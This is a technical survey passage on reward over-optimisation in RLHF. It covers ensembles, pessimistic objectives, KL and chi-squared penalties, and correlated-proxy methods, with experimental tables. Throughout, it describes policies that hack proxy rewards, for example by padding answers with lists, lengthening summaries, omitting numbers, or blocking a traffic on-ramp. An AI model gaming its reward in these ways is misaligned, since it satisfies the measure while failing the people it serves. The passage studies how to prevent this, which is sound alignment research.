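Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) were the first to test ensembles against over-optimisation in language models, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They repeated Gao's gold-reward experiment with open models, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters, a policy with 1.4 billion, and proxies with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members, which started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same comparisons. Only the random seed differed, which changed the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the data. In half of the experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human judges.

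In best-of-n sampling with 44-million-parameter proxy reward models, ensembles improved the final gold reward over the average single model by about 30% when the labels were clean and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. The experiments used up to 12,500 responses per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. Neither the minimum nor the variance rule (with λ = 0.5) showed over-optimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

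In reinforcement learning with PPO and no KL penalty, the two pessimistic rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated the rest without notably lowering the gold reward. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which significantly lowered the final gold reward. Ensembles also helped at every proxy size and every amount of data tested, so they add to the benefit of using a larger reward model.

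### Models that agree until the policy moves

Coste and colleagues concluded that pessimistic ensembles practically eliminate over-optimisation in best-of-n. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were more negative in *Helping or Herding?*, where they used human preferences instead of a gold model's labels.

They suspected that models fine-tuned from one pretrained network are too alike. To test this, they pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each network five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue, and summarising news without contradicting the source.

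Bradley-Terry training does not fix the overall level of a model's scores, so the minimum across models could be meaningless. To prevent this in the two tasks with preference data, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair.

Held-out accuracy did not reveal how much the 25 models would disagree once their scores were optimised. For every task and size, the standard deviation of their accuracy on held-out comparisons was at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time, both for summaries of Reddit posts and for helpful dialogue. Models that shared a pretraining seed with the selecting model also gave its choices higher scores than the other models did. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement further, especially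 with a weak KL penalty.

Ensembles with different pretraining seeds did better than those with different fine-tuning seeds. In best-of-n selection of Reddit summaries with 3-billion-parameter reward models, a larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than one from the starting policy in 90% of cases for a pretraining ensemble, 87.3% for a fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% for a single model. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's reward often fell while the training objective improved. This was most common with single models and rarest with pretraining ensembles, where it happened only at the smallest model size. PaLM 2, a separate language model that had not seen the preference data, detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model did, so an evaluator trained on the same data as the ensemble may overstate how well the ensemble works.

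The choice of rule mattered less than the choice of seeds. Taking the mean usually performed at or near the best, and taking the minimum was generally worse. More cautious rules did slightly better only for the smaller models on Reddit summaries.

### Errors that all members share

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for patterns in the policies' outputs that came from their reward models. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against a pretraining ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. Training separately against three of the ensemble's five members had the same effect. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the original post. News summaries, which were rewarded only for consistency with the source, became shorter and omitted numbers, since a vague summary is less likely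 to contradict the source.

No ensemble rule can prevent these failures, because all the models score such responses highly, so the variance is low and even the minimum is high. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement measures uncertainty well for close calls but understates it far from the training data, where every network may extrapolate the same trend.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) formalise this result in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. Suppose each reward model is drawn independently from some distribution, such as the outcomes of repeated training runs, with average reward function r̄. They prove that the gap in gold reward between the policy optimised against the mean of an n-model ensemble and the policy optimised against r̄ shrinks as 1/√n. The ensemble's policy converges to the right one if r̄ equals the gold reward, but if r̄ is biased,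 it converges to the policy that is best for the biased reward.

The proof has two parts. First, two reward functions that are close on the reference policy's responses lead to policies with similar gold reward. Second, the typical distance between r̄ and the average of n independent draws shrinks as 1/√n. If each model's error is a shared bias of 1 plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 100 models reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.1 but leaves the bias at 1.

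The condition r̄ = gold reward is hard to meet because models trained with different seeds on one dataset are independent only given that dataset. Any quirk in the data, such as a run of mislabelled pairs, affects all of them and so becomes part of r̄. The theorem also guarantees little for ensembles of practical size, because the constant in front of 1/√n can be as large as e^(2R/β)/β, where R is the largest absolute score. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 5 billion. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not run experiments with ensembles.

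### One adversary for the whole policy

The minimum rule lets the adversary pick a different ensemble member for each response. But there is only one true reward function, and it is unlikely to be as low as the ensemble's lowest estimate for every response. Zhang and colleagues' method, AdvPO, therefore restricts the adversary to one reward function for all of the policy's responses.

It also replaces the ensemble with a single reward model. The score is φ · e(x, y), where e is the vector in the network's last layer (the embedding of the prompt and response) and φ holds the weights that convert it to a number. Zhang and colleagues sum up the training data in a matrix

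M = cI + the sum of e eᵀ over all training responses,

where I is the identity matrix and c is a small constant that makes M invertible. The uncertainty of a response is

b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e),

where b sets the confidence level. It is small if the embedding points in a direction that is common in the training data and large if it points in a rare one. M⁻¹ needs to be computed only once, so checking a response costs little. The theory behind the formula assumes an infinitely wide network.

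The adversary may choose any weights φ in a region around the fitted weights φ̂, namely those for which (φ − φ̂)ᵀ M (φ − φ̂) is at most b². Let g be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus the average embedding of a set of reference responses, such as good answers written by people. The policy's advantage over the reference responses is φ · g, and its lowest value in the region is

φ̂ · g − b · √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g).

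AdvPO's penalty depends only on the average embedding, so it is milder than a separate penalty on each response. Suppose M is the identity matrix and b = 1, and the policy's embedding differs from the reference by (3, 0) on one prompt and by (0, 4) on another. Separate penalties would be 3 and 4, for an average of 3.5. The average difference is (1.5, 2), which has length 2.5, so AdvPO's penalty is 2.5. The length of an average vector is never greater than the average of the vectors' lengths, so AdvPO's penalty never exceeds the average of the separate penalties.

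In an experiment with a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model and 7-billion-parameter proxies, this uncertainty grew as the gap between the proxy and gold rewards widened. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less well, particularly on Reddit summaries. Zhang and colleagues then trained policies on human preferences and had GPT-4 and human judges compare their responses in pairs. The table shows how often AdvPO won and lost; the remaining comparisons were ties.

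| Opponent | Dialogue: won, lost | Reddit summaries: won, lost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31%, 20% | 75%, 18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5%, 25% | 55%, 39% |
| Same uncertainty, penalty on each response | 36%, 24.5% | 67%, 30% |
| Ensemble of three 3B models | 43%, 30.5% | 77%, 20% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5%, 30.5% | 74%, 17% |

On summaries, AdvPO beats its own version without reference responses by as much as it beats PPO, so much of its gain must come from the reference responses, which were of high quality in this dataset. The fairest test of the adversary is the comparison with PPO that also uses reference responses, where AdvPO's lead falls from 57 points to 16. A lead of 10 points on dialogue, where the reference responses were noisier, suggests that the adversary contributes something.

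### Imitation as a form of pessimism

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* reaches a method that needs no explicit measure of uncertainty. It starts from an adversary that pays for fitting the comparisons badly:

max over π of min over r of η · E[r(policy) − r(baseline) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)] + L(r).

Here L(r) is the Bradley-Terry loss on the comparisons and η sets the strength of the pessimism. When the adversary lowers the score of the policy's responses, L(r) rises sharply where the comparisons determine the reward well and hardly at all where they do not.

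This looks hard to compute, but three steps simplify it. The first is to swap the maximum and the minimum, which is allowed if the set of reward functions is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. The best policy for a fixed r is then the known solution of the KL-penalised objective, which achieves a value of β ln Z(x). Finally, one writes r in terms of that policy, as in DPO: r = β ln(π/π₀) + β ln Z. The reward of the baseline response enters with a minus sign, so the two ln Z terms cancel. Apart from a constant, what remains is

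DPO loss + ηβ · E[−ln π(baseline response)].

The second term is the standard supervised loss for imitating given responses. If the baseline consists of the chosen responses in the dataset, the method amounts to DPO plus imitation of those responses, a combination practitioners had already tried without this justification.

The imitation term also discourages the policy from moving probability onto responses that no label covers, which DPO alone allows. If A is preferred to B in the only comparison, the DPO loss is equally low for a policy that always returns A and for one that splits its output between A and an unlabelled response C. The imitation term is lowest when the policy always returns A.

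The paper also proves that the method's shortfall in true reward, relative to any given policy, shrinks as 1/√N in the number of comparisons N, provided the data cover that policy well. This means that a reward function that is accurate on the training pairs cannot be far off on that policy's responses. The data need not cover bad responses. The guarantee also assumes that the true reward belongs to the set of reward functions considered, and swapping the maximum and minimum relies on a convexity condition that neural networks do not generally satisfy.

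The measured gains were modest. GPT-4 compared answers from two 7-billion-parameter models trained with the method to answers from their DPO counterparts, on 150 prompts each. The new method won 56% and 54% of the time, within two standard errors (about 8 points) of an even split. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures length-adjusted wins against GPT-4, it scored 23.3% to DPO's 21.2% for one model and 15.5% to 15.4% for the other. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell much less than under DPO. The paper treats such a fall as a sign of over-optimisation, though it is not the same as a loss of quality.

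### Distilling a family of reward models

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, bring explicit reward models back into this kind of training. The policy learns to match a reward model's score differences instead of learning from the labels directly. The loss is the squared error from the online regression method, with the reference policy in place of the current one and β in place of 1/η. Because real-valued scores are finite, the target gap between two responses is also finite, whereas the DPO loss pushes the gap toward infinity when each pair has a single label.

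To allow for errors in the reward model, one method takes a family of plausible reward models and looks for the policy with the largest advantage over the reference policy π₀ under the least favourable member. For a single reward function r with best policy π_r, the greatest advantage net of the KL penalty is β ln Z − E[r], with the expectation taken under π₀. This equals β · KL(π₀ ‖ π_r), because ln(π₀/π_r) = ln Z − r/β. The least favourable member is therefore the one whose best policy is closest to the reference, as measured by KL(π₀ ‖ π_r). In practice, the method picks the reward model that the current policy π already matches best and adds a penalty on KL(π₀ ‖ π).

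As before, this reasoning swaps a maximum and a minimum, so the family has to contain the weighted averages of its members, which a list of separate models does not. Suppose the reference policy produces A and B equally often, one reward model scores A higher by 2, and another scores B higher by 2. The safest policy is then the reference, but a policy fitted to either model would score worse than the reference under the other.

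Fisch and colleagues tested the method on a length bias they controlled. They relabelled Reddit summaries with a gold model and built training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. For each training set, they trained five reward models on subsets with different shares of wins for the longer summary, so the models differed in how much they rewarded length. The pessimistic versions did significantly better than DPO and the related method IPO on biased training sets, and about as well on unbiased ones.

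Training the reward models on different subsets of the data partly addresses the errors that Eisenstein's ensembles shared. Different seeds would probably have produced five models with the same bias toward length, while different subsets produced models whose length biases differed. But the researchers had to know in advance that length was the problem. The people who trained the dialogue models had no reason to build subsets with different shares of lists.

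### Rare comparisons that mislead

Pessimism protects against bad responses that look good. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) point out in *Sail into the Headwind* that chance can also make good responses look bad. They call the first error Type I reward hacking and the second Type II, although in Type II the policy unlearns a good response it could already produce, rather than exploiting anything. Both errors arise when a response appears in very few comparisons.

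Suppose a good response has a true reward of 1 and a bad one has 0. If the data contain only one comparison between them, the Bradley-Terry model gives a 27% chance that its label favors the bad response. DPO trains on that label as it would on any other.

Rashidinejad and Tian prove that in a problem with three responses, DPO, IPO and SimPO (a variant without a reference policy) all lose more than 0.15 of true reward with a probability of about 10%, however many comparisons there are. A method with a chi-squared penalty does too, for some settings. If a pair appears on average once in N comparisons, it appears exactly once with a probability of at least 1/e, and its single label is wrong with a probability of 1/(1 + e), or 27%. Multiplying 1/e by 1/(1 + e) gives the 10%. Staying close to the initial policy does not help, because that policy may already give the bad response substantial probability.

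Their pessimistic method, POWER, uses an adversary like the one above but replaces the KL penalty with an entropy term weighted in inverse proportion to response length, which discourages long answers. They prove that POWER finds the best policy in their Type I example given enough data. In their Type II example, it loses more than 0.2 of true reward, even though the initial policy was already the best available. The adversary lowers the reward of responses that the data do not support, which does not help when the data happen to make a good response look bad.

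For Type II, the labels change during training. Each label starts at its recorded value and moves step by step towards the value at which the pair would no longer change the policy. A common pair affects the policy strongly, so the policy learns the preference before the label has moved far, while a rare pair's label moves first and the policy stays near its starting point.

The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for 8-billion-parameter Llama models. "Existing" means the preference data came from other models, and "own" means the initial model wrote the responses.

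| Method | HelpSteer2, existing | HelpSteer2, own | UltraFeedback, existing | UltraFeedback, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.5% | 40.9% | 22.5% | 44.2% |
| DPO with imitation | 18.3% | 39.9% | 19.1% | 46.0% |
| SimPO | 25.4% | 43.2% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| POWER | 29.6% | 43.5% | 23.7% | 46.9% |
| POWER with changing labels | 31.5% | 47.2% | 27.0% | 49.0% |

The full method performs best in every column, and its dynamic labels add 2.0 to 3.6 points. The effect of pessimism alone is harder to isolate, because SimPO, which adjusts for length but is not pessimistic, achieves more than half of POWER's gain over DPO in the first column and beats POWER in the third. Adding imitation, which is supposed to act as an adversary, improves DPO in only one of the four settings.

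### A penalty with a known error rate

All of these methods contain a constant that sets how much a unit of uncertainty should cost. Conformal prediction, a general statistical technique, can measure that constant instead. A developer collects m responses with trusted ratings on the same scale as the scores. For each one, the developer computes by how many units of uncertainty the reward model overrated it,

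s = (score − rating) / uncertainty,

and sorts the results. Let q be the value that a share 1 − α of them do not exceed, with a small correction for finite m. For a new response from the same distribution, the true rating is at least

score − q · uncertainty

with a probability of at least 1 − α. The reason is simply that the new value of s is equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1 values. The guarantee needs no assumption about the reward model. It would hold even if the uncertainties were random numbers, but the bound would then be too loose to be useful.

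Optimisation breaks the condition that the new response comes from the same distribution, but the damage is limited in best-of-n. The bound fails for the winner only if it fails for at least one of the n candidates, which has a probability of at most nα. Choosing the candidate with the highest lower bound is therefore a pessimistic version of best-of-n with a guarantee. To keep the failure rate to at most 10% at n = 16, α must be 0.1/16, or about 0.6%, and estimating such a rare event takes at least 159 rated responses. At n = 1,000 it takes at least 9,999. Reinforcement learning does not limit how much more likely a response can become, so the same argument gives no protection there.

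### Does uncertainty mark bad responses?

Penalising uncertainty improves a policy only if uncertainty is high where the reward model's scores are too high. If uncertainty is high for errors in both directions, the penalty falls as heavily on underrated responses as on overrated ones. Zhang and colleagues found that uncertainty rises with the gap between proxy and gold reward, but they measured this on responses from a policy in training, where optimisation had already selected for overrated responses.

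Bukharin and colleagues found that the correlation between uncertainty and gold reward was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on adversarial examples they had found by search. In a linear fit, uncertainty therefore explained about 0.25% of the variation in gold reward among ordinary responses and 49% among adversarial ones (the squared correlations).

The premise of pessimism is therefore nearly false for the responses a policy produces at the start of training, but largely true for those found by searching for the reward model's errors. With little optimisation, subtracting uncertainty mostly adds noise to the ranking. The amount of optimisation may also explain why Coste and Eisenstein disagreed about the mean. Eisenstein's best-of-n experiments stopped at 64 responses, or 3.2 nats, where the mean did about as well as the alternatives. Coste's went to 8.4 nats, where the mean over-optimised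 on noisy labels and the pessimistic rules did not. The two studies also used different models and labels, which could account for some or all of the disagreement.

The correlation of −0.70 describes only the adversarial examples that the search found. The reward models in Eisenstein's dialogue experiment made a different kind of error. All five gave lists high scores, so a penalty on disagreement would have left those scores almost unchanged.

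## Keeping the policy close to a reference policy

Unlike a penalty on disagreement, a penalty on distance from the reference policy does not have to detect the reward model's errors. The usual example is the KL penalty in the standard RLHF objective, and the case for it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The reward model is accurate on the responses that the reference policy produces.
2. A policy at a small KL divergence from the reference policy produces mostly the same responses.
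3. Its gains in proxy reward are therefore mostly real.

The first premise holds only on average. Developers check the reward model's accuracy on a sample of responses, and a sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of missing a response that the reference policy produces once in a million draws.

A limit on KL divergence guarantees that the policy stays close to the reference policy only when the limit is very small. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance between the two policies by √(KL/2), so a policy at 0.02 nats has moved at most a tenth of its probability. Best-of-16 sampling, at 1.8 nats, moves 78%.

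The conclusion doesn't follow even when both premises are true, because the average error depends on the size of errors as well as their frequency. If a policy replaces one response in 100 with one that the proxy overrates by 1,000, its average proxy reward rises by 10. The argument works if errors are at most B in either direction, since moving a share δ of the probability then changes the average error by at most 2Bδ.

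### When errors have no limit

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that without such a limit, the outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−ax) for every positive a. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the normal distribution.

If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. Such a policy can be constructed by choosing a high threshold t and multiplying the probability of every response that scores above t by the same factor. The KL divergence is then roughly the new total probability of these responses times the logarithm of that factor, while their contribution to the average proxy reward is more than that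 probability times t. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t.

Suppose, for example, that the error exceeds t with probability t^(−3) for every t above 1, and that a policy raises this probability to t^(−0.8). The last column shows √(2K), the most that a policy could gain from a normal error with a standard deviation of 1 at the same KL divergence K. This limit follows from the inequality behind the earlier limit on gold reward.

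| t | Chance, reference policy | Chance, new policy | Gain in proxy reward | KL (nats) | Limit for a normal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^(−6) | 2.5% | 3.7 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| 100,000 | 10^(−15) | 0.01% | 15 | 0.0024 | 0.07 |
| 10^10 | 10^(−30) | 10^(−8) | 150 | 0.0000005 | 0.001 |

If errors are independent of quality, the overrated responses are of average quality, so optimisation does not change the true reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although quality does not fall in this example.

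The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training would find them. The reference policy would produce the responses in the second row about once in 10^15 draws. Reinforcement learning can reach rare responses in steps, but Kwa and colleagues think the KL divergence would more likely grow large along with the proxy reward than approach zero.

A KL penalty can work when the proxy's errors are light-tailed. The best KL-penalised policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by e^(quality/β) · e^(error/β), up to a constant. If quality and error are independent, the error factor doesn't change the policy's average quality. Lowering β then raises average quality without limit, provided quality itself has no upper limit.

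Kwa and colleagues state this result for all light-tailed errors, but it fails for exponential ones. If the error is exponential with mean 1 and quality is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, average quality rises by only 1 as β falls to 1. Below that, the objective has no maximum, because a policy can gain proxy reward from errors faster than its KL penalty grows. The result requires large errors to be rarer than under any exponential distribution.

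Independence between error and quality matters just as much. The same paper gives a counterexample in which quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when quality is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The proxy is right on average at every level of quality, and its errors are light-tailed. But an extremely high score almost always comes from a mediocre response with a large error, so selecting for ever higher scores returns average quality to its starting level.

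### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores on random tokens looked approximately normally distributed, as did the larger model's scores on the written texts. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce.

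Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so the experiments also included a direct search for high-scoring sequences. The best one scored 2.24, but its probability under Llama was about e^(−1,340). A policy that returned it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and would gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Best-of-n reaches that divergence only when n is about 1.7 million. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also describes common open reward models as often approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts, and its experiments make the rewards heavy-tailed artificially.

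The evidence is indirect because it concerns scores, not errors, and a better search might find more extreme sequences. If it holds, heavy tails do not explain the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality depend on each other, in that the features that earn undeserved reward may also make a response worse. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not steer it away from those features, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty acts like early stopping.

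Developers can also rule out heavy tails by clipping the reward to a fixed range. This is reasonable when extreme scores carry little information. But clipping would be dangerous for a trading agent, because the agent would treat a large loss and a ruinous one alike if both fell below the range.

### Why chi-squared divergence blocks the route

Let w be the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. KL divergence is the policy's average of ln w, and chi-squared divergence, as defined earlier, is the policy's average of w, minus 1. In the table above, w is about 25,000, 10^11 and 10^22 for the overrated responses. These ratios add little to the KL divergence because it uses their logarithms, but the chi-squared divergences are about 630, ten million and 10^14.

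The protection is general. A policy's average error differs from the reference policy's by the average of (w − 1) · error under the reference policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most

√χ² · (standard deviation of the error).

The errors in the example have a standard deviation of 0.87, so at a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 no policy can gain more than 0.087 from them. The bound applies to any errors with finite variance, including many heavy-tailed distributions, but it does not limit the gain when the variance is infinite.

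Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply the same inequality to learned reward models. If ε² is the average squared error in score differences on the reference policy's responses, the typical error when one of the two responses comes from the new policy is at most about ε · √(1 + χ²). This bound links accuracy on one policy's responses to accuracy on another's, a step the original argument lacked.

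Huang and colleagues change one line of DPO by adding half the chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty, with the same coefficient β. At the optimum, the reward equals β(w + ln w) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where w is the policy's probability of a response divided by the reference policy's. In DPO, the first term is β ln w. The KL penalty is still needed because under a pure chi-squared penalty the best policy may give some responses zero probability, and their rewards then can't be recovered from w.

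If rewards lie between 0 and R, a KL penalty allows a response to become up to about e^(R/β) times as likely as it is under the reference policy, while the combined penalty limits this to about 1 + R/β times. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, those limits are about 22,000 and 11.

One of their examples shows why this matters. A reference policy returns a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time, each of two unusual responses 0.5% of the time, and a worthless response the rest of the time. One unusual response is worth 1 and the other 0. A dataset of 100 comparisons has a 13% chance of containing neither unusual response, and the reward model may then score the one worth 0 above the one worth 1.

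With β = 0.1, the KL-penalised policy returns the worthless unusual response 60% of the time. Its average true reward is 0.20, below the reference policy's 0.26. With the combined penalty, the policy returns that response 3% of the time and earns 0.47. A larger β raises the KL-penalised policy's average true reward, but never above 0.42.

Huang and colleagues also prove that their method's shortfall relative to any other policy shrinks as √((1 + χ²)/n), where n is the number of comparisons and χ² is the other policy's divergence from the reference. With enough comparisons, the method can therefore perform nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. DPO's guarantee, by contrast, depends on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent. DPO with an added imitation term fails on the same example. The new guarantee has a large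 constant that grows as e^(2R), and the best β depends on quantities that the developer doesn't know.

### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formalizes the premise that the proxy is accurate near the reference policy. It calls a proxy r-correlated if the proxy has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. The two rewards may differ by any amount elsewhere.

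They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This is a stricter condition than over-optimisation. In the earlier invented best-of-n curve, gold reward peaked at 6.25 nats and fell back to its starting level at 25, so over-optimisation began at 6.25 nats and reward hacking in this sense began after 25.

The definition also covers agents that act in many steps, for which Laidlaw and colleagues measure distance between occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less. If a policy gives a diabetic patient slightly too little insulin at every step, its actions differ little from the reference policy's, but over time the patient's glucose leaves the healthy range and the occupancy measure changes a great deal. For a chatbot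 that writes a single response, the distance between actions and the distance between occupancy measures are the same.

Their objective is

maximise E[proxy] − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²),

where χ² compares the occupancy measures of the policy and the reference policy, and σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. A perfectly correlated proxy needs no penalty. They call the method occupancy-regularised policy optimisation, or ORPO. Since nobody can compute χ² exactly in a large environment, they train a second network, a discriminator, to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and estimate the ratio w from its output.

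They tested the penalties in five settings: merging traffic, lockdown policy in a simulated pandemic, insulin dosing, a grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes, and RLHF with a small proxy and a larger gold reward model. In the traffic simulation, the proxy rewards average speed, and a policy trained without a penalty blocks the on-ramp, which lets cars already on the motorway drive faster. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, with the best coefficient for each penalty.

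| Penalty | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
| Chi-squared, occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |

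In experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, any penalty did far better than none. When the penalty applied to actions, the choice between KL and chi-squared hardly mattered. When it applied to occupancy measures, chi-squared did better in all four settings, although KL did better in the traffic and pandemic simulations when the penalty covered only states. The evidence for language models is weak, because chi-squared's lead of 0.13 is about half the standard deviation of the KL result across runs. The researchers also chose each penalty coefficient by the true reward it produced, which a developer cannot observe.

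### The worst reward with correlation r

ORPO optimizes a single proxy reward with a penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) instead treats every function that has correlation r with the proxy as a possible true reward, and trains the policy for the worst case among them.

Shift and scale both rewards so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Any permitted true reward then has the form

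true = r · proxy + √(1 − r²) · N,

where N is the part of the true reward that the proxy misses. N also has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and it is uncorrelated with the proxy. The adversary's only choice is N.

The policy's average of N equals the average of (w − 1) · N under the reference policy, so it is at least −√χ². But the adversary cannot reach this limit if the policy has made high-scoring behaviour more common. That part of the change in w follows the proxy, and N is uncorrelated with the proxy. Its squared size is E[proxy]², so the lowest possible average of N is −√(χ² − E[proxy]²). The guaranteed gain over the reference policy is therefore

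r · E[proxy] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E[proxy]²).

Liu and colleagues derive the same formula with Lagrange multipliers. The worst-case reward function penalises whatever the policy does more often than the reference policy, beyond what the proxy accounts for.

Suppose a policy has raised the proxy by one standard deviation, at a chi-squared divergence of 2. The second square root is then 1, and the guaranteed gain is r − √(1 − r²). At r = 0.9 this is 0.9 − 0.44 = 0.46. At r = 0.6 it is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the policy may be worse than the reference policy. The guaranteed gain is zero near r = 0.71.

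Laidlaw and colleagues had already proved a looser bound, (E[proxy] − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r in the same units. It gives 0.43 and −0.22 in these two cases. Both bounds are positive under exactly the same condition,

E[proxy] > √((1 − r²) · χ²),

so the new formula does not certify any policy that the old one could not. It gives a more accurate figure for the size of the gain, and training on it can lead to a different policy.

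Best-of-n has a chi-squared divergence of (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) from the reference policy, provided no response repeats. If proxy scores follow the same normal distribution for every prompt, a guaranteed gain in true reward requires a correlation r between proxy and true reward above 0.21 for best-of-2, 0.76 for best-of-16, 0.91 for best-of-64 and 0.99 for best-of-1,000. When the proxy and true reward are jointly normal, a reward model that ranks 80% of random pairs correctly has r = 0.81, which is enough for best-of-16 but not for best-of-64. In practice, best-of-n often keeps improving well beyond the largest n with a guaranteed gain, because the reward model's errors are not the worst possible ones.

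Liu and colleagues also offer a linear version to make the adversary less extreme. In this version, the true reward must be a sum of known features with nonnegative weights. In the traffic simulation, the features include speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. The adversary's weights show which features leave the policy most exposed.

### Results in five environments

Liu and colleagues used the same five kinds of environment. The RLHF proxy had 70 million parameters and the gold model had 8 billion. They compared their max-min method with ORPO and a version of ORPO that trains the discriminator more thoroughly. The table gives true rewards in each environment's own units and worst-case rewards on the normalised scale, where the reference policy scores 0.

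| Environment | r | True: reference | True: ORPO | True: max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin (thousands) | 0.9 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| RLHF | 0.4 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

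The max-min policies have better worst-case performance than ORPO in every environment, by very large factors in the first two rows. Some advantage was expected because they were trained for worst-case performance. ORPO gets higher true reward in three of the five environments. An ensemble of five reward models reached 16.12 in the RLHF setting, less than either method.

Training the discriminator thoroughly accounts for part of the improvement. It raised ORPO's worst case from −27.5 to −8.8 for insulin, but lengthened the run from about 7 hours to 37. For tomatoes, it raised the worst case to −1.09, which is better than the max-min result. The linear version had the best true reward in the pandemic simulation, −9.9, but its worst case over all correlated rewards was about −682,000.

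Every worst-case figure in the table is negative. The reference policy scores 0 on this measure for any value of r, so a developer who cared only about the worst case would do better to keep it than to train a new policy. A method that fully solved its own max-min problem could not score below 0, so the training process or the estimate of χ² must fall well short of what the formula assumes.

### Sensitivity to r

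The value of r is an assumption about a reward that nobody can observe directly. Liu and colleagues trained policies at nine values of r in four of the environments. The table shows the true reward of the max-min policies.

| r | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1,428 | −18.5 | −169 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | −1,313 | −16.3 | −150 | 7.79 |
| 0.3 | −750 | −19.3 | −118 | 7.68 |
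| 0.4 | −733 | −19.2 | −114 | 8.24 |
| 0.5 | −1,034 | −13.8 | −125 | 7.38 |
| 0.6 | −1,323 | −13.2 | −96 | 6.65 |
| 0.7 | −1,399 | −11.0 | −52 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | −1,359 | −11.2 | −33 | 1.02 |
| 0.9 | −1,337 | −11.1 | −48 | 0.37 |
| Reference policy | −1,004 | −12.0 | −80 | 5.96 |

In 23 of the 36 settings, the trained policy earned less true reward than the reference policy, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw's definition. No value of r produced a policy that beat the reference policy in more than two environments. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate r, around 0.3 to 0.4, but those values did badly in the pandemic and insulin simulations.

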